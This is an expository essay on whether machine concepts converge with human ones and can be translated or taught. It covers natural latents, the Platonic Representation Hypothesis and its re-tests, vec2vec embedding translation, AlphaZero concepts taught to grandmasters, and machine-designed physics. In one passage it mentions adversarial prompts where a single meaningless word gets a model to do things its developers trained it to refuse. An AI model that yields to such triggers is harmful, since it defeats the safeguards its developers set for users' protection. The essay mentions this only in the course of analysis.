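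Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 tosses and $X_2$ the last 500. For someone who doesn't know the bias, 300 heads in the first half make a similar number likely in the second. For someone who does know it, the first half is no help in predicting the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also comes close to satisfying redundancy, because either half gives a good estimate of it. If the bias is $p$, the standard error (the typical size of the mistake) is

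$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}} \le \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.02$$

With a true bias of 0.6, each half will usually give an estimate between 0.56 and 0.64.

The parity of the number of heads (whether it is odd or even) is just as definite a fact about the tosses, but it can't be determined if even one toss is missing, because it depends on how that toss landed. For someone who has seen only half of the tosses, odd and even are practically equally likely. Parity therefore fails the redundancy condition. If Bob keeps track of only the coin's bias, nobody can recover the parity from his latent.

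Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee a translation for any latent Bob might use to explain the connection between the two parts if and only if her own latent is natural. The "if" direction has a short proof. Given the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Both equal Alice's latent, so her latent is independent of itself given Bob's, which is possible only if it doesn't vary. The value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

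For the "only if" direction, Bob could use the complete list of the first 500 tosses as his latent, or the complete list of the last 500. Either would trivially satisfy mediation. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever list Bob picks, so each list must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether the majority were heads or tails, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Someone who has seen the second batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a fair toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

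The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, agree on how to divide their observations, and each have a latent that accounts for every connection between the parts. People and machines are least likely to make the same predictions where machine concepts are most interesting. If AlphaZero can predict the winner from a position where grandmasters can't, the theorem doesn't apply to that position. It may still apply to other parts of chess, since the agents need to agree only about the observations it is applied to.

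The guarantee also works in only one direction. If Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, her natural concepts can be recovered from the machine's, but the machine may represent much more that she can't recover from hers. Each latent is a function of the other only if both are natural. Even then, the function might be too complicated for anyone to find or follow. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

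### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known evidence that real networks converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues compare photographs and sentences to those shadows, and suggest that networks are recovering the reality that produces them.

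"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world, in which each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Suppose a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its best representation $f$ satisfies

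$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c$$

The left side measures how similar the network's representations of $a$ and $b$ are. The fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would by chance, and $c$ is a constant. Events occur together equally often whether someone photographs or describes them, so a network trained on the pictures and another trained on the descriptions would learn the same similarities. But real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues also admit that it is hard to see how any picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

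To measure convergence, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. With $n$ items and $k$ neighbours, the score is

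$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$. A score of 1 means that all the neighbours match, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the scores only reached 0.16, which means that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

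Good predictions alone may not be enough to produce convergence. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes a simplified type of network that can converge perfectly, even though most of its lowest-error solutions have representations that don't match. If such networks do converge, something in training must favour the matching solutions.

### Three re-tests

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons similarity scores can rise even if networks aren't converging. Measures that compare the overall layout of two sets of activations give higher scores when each activation is a longer list of numbers, even if the data are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances to match by chance.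 Larger models usually have longer activations and more layers, so both effects would make them seem to converge.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and then repeating the whole measurement, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed no more than 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

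$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a common measure of overall layout and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. They called this the *Aristotelian* hypothesis.

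Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree closely even about which items are neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's neighbour may be quite different from it because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model given a picture of a car might find a car in the same pose, while a language model given the picture's caption might find a caption about the same model of car. The two models would then have different neighbours for the same car, though both neighbours are good ones.

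In tests by Koepke and colleagues, the score for vision models compared with language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't be the whole explanation. But a test that uses ten neighbours is much stricter when there are 15 million items to choose from. When they let the number of neighbours grow to 1 per cent of the collection, the score hardly changed.

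The most likely explanation is that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction may only be agreement on broad categories. Missing information in the captions accounts for only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions brought the models closer together, but that the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

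They also found that Huh and colleagues' trend had stalled, because recent language models that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with a vision model. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between agreement and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46. With detailed descriptions of the images written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 with these descriptions shortened to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

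Herbst and colleagues also found that, with good captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type. The vision-language score is roughly twice what Huh and colleagues found, but it was also measured using ten neighbours in a collection of 1,024. It is good evidence of broad agreement, and doesn't contradict what Koepke and colleagues found about finer distinctions.

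A low score may also have more to do with wording than with concepts. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that some language models represent different captions of the same scene much more consistently than others do. Correcting for this difference changed the ranking of the models in two datasets.

Two networks could score perfectly, with all the same neighbours, without anyone knowing what either one represents. Suppose that a state in a network becomes active for horses, and also for cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes misfire, or it might represent horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights and never misfire. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't solve it, and that researchers should look at what networks do with their representations.

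### Translation without a dictionary

Text models are similar enough that researchers have translated between their representations without any matched examples. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes to summarise a text. Within one model, texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, but different models usually give the same text completely different ones. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a translator called vec2vec, which learns from one model's embeddings of some texts and another model's embeddings of different texts. In one way this is harder than the task of Quine's linguist, who can at least see the rabbit when someone says "Gavagai".

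Vec2vec maps embeddings from both models into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. Jha and colleagues trained it to meet several requirements at once:

- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from the target model's real embeddings. It should also be unable to tell in the shared space which model an embedding came from.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
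- So should one that goes to the other model's space and back. If $F_1$ translates in one direction and $F_2$ in the other, $F_2(F_1(x))$ should be close to $x$.
- Translation should preserve how similar texts are to each other.

These requirements work only if the two models arrange their texts in similar ways. If one model put recipes near chemistry and the other near travel writing, a translation that preserved the similarities would not fit the target space. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero when the researchers removed the requirement to preserve similarities. It also fell to zero when they instead removed the round trip between models or the comparison in the shared space.

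The test of the translator, vec2vec, was whether each translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. Across 20 combinations of text models, it was closer 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Some of the perfect scores aren't impressive, because three of the five models were built on the same earlier model, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. Between models built on different earlier models, untranslated embeddings did no better than chance, but vec2vec still scored at least 82 per cent.

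The translations also preserved some of the texts' content. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of 50 company emails, using only the translated embeddings.

Results were much less consistent outside ordinary text. Accuracy ranged from zero to 72 per cent when one of the models was CLIP, which had learned partly from images. On medical records, which contain jargon that rarely appears in the Wikipedia-based training data, accuracy ranged from 1 to 60 per cent for models built on different base models. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

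Jha and colleagues see their results as strong evidence for a universal structure in text representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also argues that meaning has the same structure across languages, images and sounds, but rejects the Platonic explanation as implausible metaphysics. A simpler explanation for at least some of the agreement is that people wrote the texts and took the photographs these models learned from, so the models may be converging on how people describe the world rather than on the world itself. This would make language models easier for people to understand, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a system that learns from something else.

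### Comparing machines with people

None of these experiments compared a model's concepts with a person's. Two networks' concepts could translate perfectly into each other and still group things in ways that people don't.

Colour is one area where machines and people match well. Huh and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, with similar colours close together. They also got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs.

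Guo, Chen and colleagues made a broader comparison in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* and found a weaker match. Their network, CATS Net, learns a list of 20 numbers for each of 1,000 image categories. Given the list for "apple", for example, the network classifies a picture as showing an apple or not. The researchers gave the network no information about what the categories mean.

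Guo and colleagues then compared CATS Net with two models of human meaning, using 332 concepts that appear in all three. One human model comes from people's judgements about which objects are similar. The other describes each concept along 65 dimensions based on neuroscience, including spatial, temporal and emotional ones. The researchers calculated how different each pair of concepts was in each of the three models, then correlated the differences in CATS Net with those in each human model. The correlation was 0.29 for the model based on similarity judgements and 0.14 for the one based on neuroscience.

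Both correlations are statistically significant but small, and they come from averaging 30 separately trained networks. Individual networks had a mean correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07 with the first human model and 0.03 to 0.04 with the second. Averaging probably removed quirks that each network got from its random starting point. A network trained only on labelled pictures also has little chance to learn that apples are food or that knives are dangerous, so a large language model might do much better. No network could match both human models perfectly unless the two models matched each other.

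The networks could share concepts fairly well. In a separate experiment with 100 categories, Guo and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on all of them and a "student" on 99, then trained a small translator between the two networks' lists. Using only the translated list for the missing category, the student judged pictures correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But both networks used the same ready-made image processor, which made translation easier, and a person and a machine wouldn't share one.

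### Will larger models close the gap?

Some people expect the gap between human and machine concepts to disappear as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues call this *automatic convergence*. In a few years, language models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and code, which suggests that the set of concepts they share with people has grown quickly. On this view, if the growth continues, the remaining differences will disappear without any work on translation.

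This doesn't follow, because the shared region and the machine-only region can grow at the same time. A student who catches up with a teacher and then keeps studying will share more concepts with the teacher than before, and will also have more that the teacher lacks. Hewitt and colleagues think something similar is happening with AI. The gap could seem to narrow while machines approached human performance, but they expect it to widen as machines surpass humans.

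Hewitt and colleagues also expect people and models to keep drawing some boundaries in different places, because they think adversarial examples will probably continue to exist. One kind is a prompt where a single seemingly meaningless word changes the answer. Such a word sometimes gets a model to do things that its developers trained it to refuse. A person would treat the prompts with and without the word as the same request, but the model doesn't.

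But a difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a difference in concepts. The extra word may just disrupt the model's computation, in which case there is nothing to translate. Researchers could test for a concept by checking whether the same change affects many separately trained models, and whether such examples pass the transfer test that Schut and colleagues used for chess. Either way, adversarial examples complicate translation, because a human word that fits a machine concept on ordinary inputs may not fit it on unusual ones.

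Superhuman skill is a better reason to expect new machine concepts. A program that learns Go by playing against itself, or that predicts the shapes of proteins, is under less pressure than a language model to learn human concepts if others work better. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that specialised ones may find useful shortcuts of their own. But superhuman results can also come from raw computing power rather than new concepts.

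As models get larger, they could also converge with each other but not with people. They might share more and more concepts that no human has, and be able to translate each other's representations while people understood none of them. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people would have to expand what they know to close that gap.

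## Teaching people what a machine has discovered

Experiments can partly answer whether people can expand what they know in this way. Chess is a good place to run them because programs have played better than any human for decades, and a strong program can mark a student's answers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reported that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. The obvious next step was to find out whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero.

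In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that don't appear in human games, then tried to teach some of them to four of the best players in the world.

### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and a search then follows the promising moves several turns ahead. The search records the line of play (the sequence of moves and replies) that AlphaZero chose and the lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that a plan usually has a reason, and that this reason makes the network's activations differ between the chosen line and the rejected ones.

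They represented each concept as a vector $v$, with one entry for each number in a layer's activation $z$. Multiplying each entry by the matching number and adding up the results gives $v \cdot z$, a score for how strongly a position has the concept. At every step, the chosen line should score at least as high as the rejected lines:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

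Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activation at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. $T$ is the length of the lines and $\tilde{T}$ is the last branching point. The quantity to minimise, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, is the sum of the sizes of $v$'s entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which suits the idea that a concept leaves out anything irrelevant. (A vector of nothing but zeros would also satisfy the inequalities, so a working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring the chosen line to win by some margin.)

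Suppose an activation had only three numbers. After one move, it is (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (3, 4, 0) on a rejected line. After two moves, it is (4, 6, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 4, 5) on the rejected one. Only the second number is higher on the chosen line both times, so the vector (0, 1, 0) fits. The layer the researchers studied most closely has 16,384 numbers, so a great many vectors would fit a single pair of lines. Adding more rejected lines narrows the choice.

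For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

This procedure requires no human labels, so it avoids the problem that the Othello researchers had with their probes for disc colours. However, it can find only concepts that correspond to directions.

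### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching. To test them, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes* for each vector, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from rejected ones. They also needed a student that understood chess but not the concept, so they took earlier versions of AlphaZero, saved partway through its training, and picked the latest one that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the test prototypes.

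The student trained on some of the prototypes, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Lessons from a stronger player might help whatever their subject, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students who trained on prototypes improved more, even when tested on random positions. This teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A student learned as much from fifty passes through a small set of prototypes as from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of AlphaZero's ordinary training.

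People may already know a teachable concept, so the researchers also had to look for novelty. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which gives it an expected score of about 61 per cent against the weaker one. Concepts from such positions are likely to be complex, but they aren't necessarily new to people.

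For evidence of that, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. They compared the *rank* of the two sets of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which each set varies. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', a difference of about 5 per cent. At layer 23, which helps to select the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544, respectively.

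This is suggestive, but the 412 extra directions at layer 19 are not 412 new concepts. They might arise because AlphaZero's games contain stranger positions. The researchers reply that the raw descriptions of the positions had almost the same rank in both sets (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans). That doesn't quite rule out this explanation, because an unusual arrangement of familiar pieces on familiar squares can leave the rank unchanged.

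The second filter used the same idea on individual vectors. The researchers extracted the main directions $u_i^{h}$ from the human games and $u_i^{a}$ from AlphaZero's, and measured how well $k$ directions from each set could rebuild the vector:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

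The first term is the error that remains after the best attempt with human directions, and the second is the error with AlphaZero's. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 were teachable, and 17 or 18 of those were also novel.

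"Novel" here means that human games rarely produce the pattern inside AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster might understand an idea but never have reached a position that required it. Researchers also can't use the score to tell a new idea from an old one in a new setting. Schut and colleagues think many of their concepts are of the second kind, and suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it applies to which positions.

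*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of a wider gap in another network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may have replaced these concepts with others, or may represent them in a form that is harder to detect.

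### Four grandmasters

The four players in Schut and colleagues' test had all held a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, players tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

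| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and 47 per cent afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but also "not natural". One said the positions were "very complicated", and a player found one of the ideas hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

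One puzzle shows the difficulty they faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as the grandmaster's except for that pawn. But the pawn's advance has weakened the protection around Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading nine points for six by the usual count. White still comes out ahead, but the sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

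In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king, which also goes against standard advice. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They also say it is hard to see exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

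### What the test can show

With only four players, each facing a dozen or so puzzles per phase, luck could account for much of the improvement. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight concepts improved, three stayed level, two got worse and the changes add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures. This is still fair evidence that the players improved, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

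It is harder to say why the grandmasters improved, because the study had no control group. Half an hour studying any of AlphaZero's surprising moves might teach players to distrust the obvious move, and they would then do better on the final puzzles without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. A better check would be to have a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's play in random positions, as the comparison students did in the test of teachability.

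The players also never saw a name or a definition for any concept. Schut and colleagues left these out to avoid relying on explanations that might be wrong. They taught with examples, as chess coaches often do, so the players, like Kuhn's historians, learned without a translation. If the gains are real, people can begin to learn a machine concept without any words for it.

But nobody can tell from these results whether a player learned the same concept that AlphaZero has, because many different ideas could lead to the same moves in four puzzles. If the researchers had defined the concept, they could have compared it with what the player learned.

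The players reached the level of *using*, in the sense that they applied something to new positions and got more of them right. People have only partly reached the level of *explaining*. Anyone who follows the bishop puzzle can say why the pawn on h6 matters and what would happen without it. One grandmaster gave similar reasons for the key move in the other puzzle, such as which squares it protected. These reasons explain particular moves, but nobody, including the researchers, has explained the concept that is supposed to connect them.

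### The zone of proximal development

Schut and colleagues recruited such strong players for a reason that comes from Vygotsky's theory of learning. In the posthumous collection *Mind in Society* (1978), Vygotsky imagined two children who both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old when working alone. With some guidance, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. The children would score the same on an ordinary test, though the first is ready to learn much more. In Vygotsky's terms, that child has the larger *zone of proximal development*.

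An unfamiliar machine concept is by definition one that people can't use on their own. Schut and colleagues hoped that the best chess players could learn some of these concepts with the help of puzzles. A club player shown the same puzzles might lack the background.

The zone also depends on the helper. Vygotsky had in mind an adult or a more capable classmate, who can notice where a learner has gone wrong and try something else. AlphaZero's calculations were the same whatever the player had misunderstood. The grandmasters couldn't play their own move and see how AlphaZero would reply to it, though Schut and colleagues recommend allowing this in future studies. The grandmasters also had limited time. Both restrictions suggest the test underestimates what such players could learn.

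Vygotsky's idea is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because the only way to find out whether a concept is in someone's zone of proximal development is to try to teach it.

### A test with a control group

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,155 people and a comparison group. The participants played a simple game in which they made ten moves through a network of points and collected a reward for each move. Some moves paid 200 points and others cost 50. A player who avoided all losses could earn at most 2,000 points. But a player who accepted three losses reached a part of the network where every move could pay 400, for a total of

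$$3 \times (-50) + 7 \times 400 = 2650$$

The map appeared only one step at a time, so players couldn't see the large rewards in advance. A simple learning program found the better strategy within five minutes by playing 20,000 practice games.

Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. From the second generation on, each person chose a player from the previous generation to learn from. People knew the candidates' scores but not which candidates were machines. They watched and copied the chosen player's moves, then tried for themselves. Every network was new, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

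In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and in 9 of them people were still using it in the last generation, four steps removed from any machine. People in the populations that began with machines scored about 405 points more than the others when they could learn from the machines directly, and 229 more by the end.

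This shows that people can pick up a machine's discovery just by watching, and teach it to others in the same way. Participants wrote down how they approached the game, though nobody else saw their notes. In each later generation of the populations with machines, 30 to 50 per cent of participants mentioned deliberately accepting losses. They could at least state the strategy, which is a step towards explaining it, but the count doesn't show how many could also say why it worked.

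The experiment is weaker evidence about unfamiliar concepts. Every adult knows the idea of losing a little now to gain more later. The machine discovered that it applied to this game, and people who had seen it work had little trouble recognising it. Brinkmann and colleagues also designed the game to produce a strategy of suitable difficulty. In pilot versions, people found the simple strategies without help, and could not learn or pass on the ones that needed long and exact sequences of moves. Vygotsky would have expected both results, which suggest that the range of discoveries people miss but can still learn by watching may be narrow.

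### How human Go changed

Go players have been learning from machines for much longer, without anyone organising it. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 only once in 10,000 times. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a stronger version the next year and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Similar programs soon became available to everyone, and serious players now routinely use them to study and to review their games.

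*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo preferred. The move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 51 per cent, the player's move scores 97.

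The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues looked at the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in their records. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, they scored only 0.09 points lower, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

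Professionals might simply have memorised what the programs play. Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would be of little use:

- About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21.
- Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.

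They conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Some of what players learned must have carried over to positions they hadn't studied.

The study compares play before and after 2016, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the difference. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes this less likely. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Younger players also gained considerably more than older ones.

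It is less clear whether the players were learning machine concepts. A program that grades every move immediately can help people get better at using ideas they already know, and this alone could have raised the scores. Nobody extracted concepts from the Go programs and tested professionals on them, as Schut and colleagues did in chess. Players also made more novel moves, which suggests that the programs changed what they thought worth trying, but a new move can come from a familiar idea.

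Professionals can use whatever they learned, but we can't tell from records of their moves how much of it they can explain. Kim's remark that players can describe move 37 at length but cannot generalise it suggests that their explanations are incomplete. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now justify their moves in English, which may help if the reasons they give are the real ones.

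### Variables without names

People and machines share the pieces and rules of a board game, but a physicist studying an unfamiliar system may not even know which quantities to measure. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) wanted a machine to work this out from video. One of their test cases was a double pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of another rod. Physicists describe its state with four variables: the angles of the two rods and how fast each angle is changing.

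The researchers trained a network to predict the next frames of a video. The network had to compress each pair of frames from nearly 100,000 numbers into a much shorter list. The researchers then counted each list's neighbours to estimate how many independent quantities the lists contained. If the lists lie along a curve, doubling the search distance around any one of them finds about twice as many others. If they lie on a surface, it finds about four times as many, and in $d$ dimensions about $2^d$ times as many.

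For the double pendulum, the answer was four. Chen and colleagues had rounded their estimates to even numbers, reasoning that positions and speeds come in pairs, so the result relied slightly on human knowledge of physics. They then trained a second network to compress each list into exactly four numbers.

These four numbers are useful for long predictions, in which each predicted frame becomes the input for the next. Networks that used 64 or 8,192 numbers soon produced blurs or an empty background, but predictions that passed through the four numbers stayed stable.

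It is much harder to say what any one of the four represents. Another small network could work out both angles from all four together, with an error of about 10 degrees, and could estimate the speeds more roughly. So the four numbers contain much of what a physicist would want to know, but this doesn't mean that one of them is an angle. Even a single pendulum, with angle $\theta$ and speed $\omega$, has other complete descriptions. In suitable units, two variables could be

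$$a = \theta + \omega, \qquad b = \theta - \omega$$

This description is complete, since $\theta = (a+b)/2$ and $\omega = (a-b)/2$, but no one would think to name $a$ or $b$. A network can mix its variables in much more complicated ways. Chen and colleagues leave translating such variables into human physics to future work.

Part of the difficulty may come from the training method, which did not reward the network for choosing variables that people would find tidy. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that variables learned without extra constraints often jump abruptly as a system moves. Requiring the variables to change smoothly produced far more orderly ones for the same systems, including the double pendulum. An unfamiliar machine concept may be one of many equally good descriptions, so it is worth having the machine produce another before trying to teach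 people the first.

Here people could only check the result, by confirming that the number of variables was right and that the predictions matched the videos. A computer could use the variables, but a person given the four numbers couldn't do anything with them. Physicists already understood this system, so they could compare the numbers with its known angles. With an unknown system, they would have no angles to use for comparison.

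### Detectors that physicists explained afterwards

Physicists have done better with machine-made designs for gravitational wave detectors. The LIGO detectors split a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms and measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths as a wave passes. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better layouts that nobody had thought of. They described a detector as a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers, with up to several hundred adjustable settings. Some settings make a component effectively disappear, so one grid can represent a huge variety of layouts.

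Their program, Urania, started from thousands of grids, adjusted the settings to improve simulated sensitivity, and removed parts that made no difference. It found at least 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's own settings for each task. The best design for studying the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars was about four times as sensitive on average. A detector with four times the range could observe more than 60 times as many collisions, because it covers that much more space.

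A high score in a simulation can be misleading. When Krenn and colleagues checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced useless designs that worked only at those frequencies. Some simplified designs also had far too much noise from heat, so the researchers had to optimise them again with longer spacings between the mirrors.

They then tried to understand three of the designs by removing every part that had little effect, replacing complicated parts with simpler ones that did the same job, and comparing what was left with effects physicists already knew. In most of the designs they examined, light enters from the far ends of the two arms rather than the corner where they meet. This arrangement responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does, but it can use weaker lasers and has one fewer thing to control.

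In the design for detecting supernovae, the light pushes on two mirrors that weigh only ten grams each. When Krenn and colleagues simulated the same detector with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move, the signal became about a thousand times weaker. They recognised this as a new version of an optical spring, a known effect in which the pressure of light makes a mirror behave as if it were attached to a spring.

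This is *explaining*, since physicists can now say why the design works and what would happen if one part were different. They could also use the same technique in other detectors. But they supplied the concept themselves rather than translating it from the machine. Urania adjusts settings and keeps whatever raises the score, and there is no sign that anything in it represents an optical spring.

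The explanations also cover only the simplified designs. The design for neutron stars was the least intuitive of the three, and the researchers accepted a version with half the sensitivity of Urania's original so that it would be simple enough to explain.

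## Metaphors and new words that machines understand and people do not

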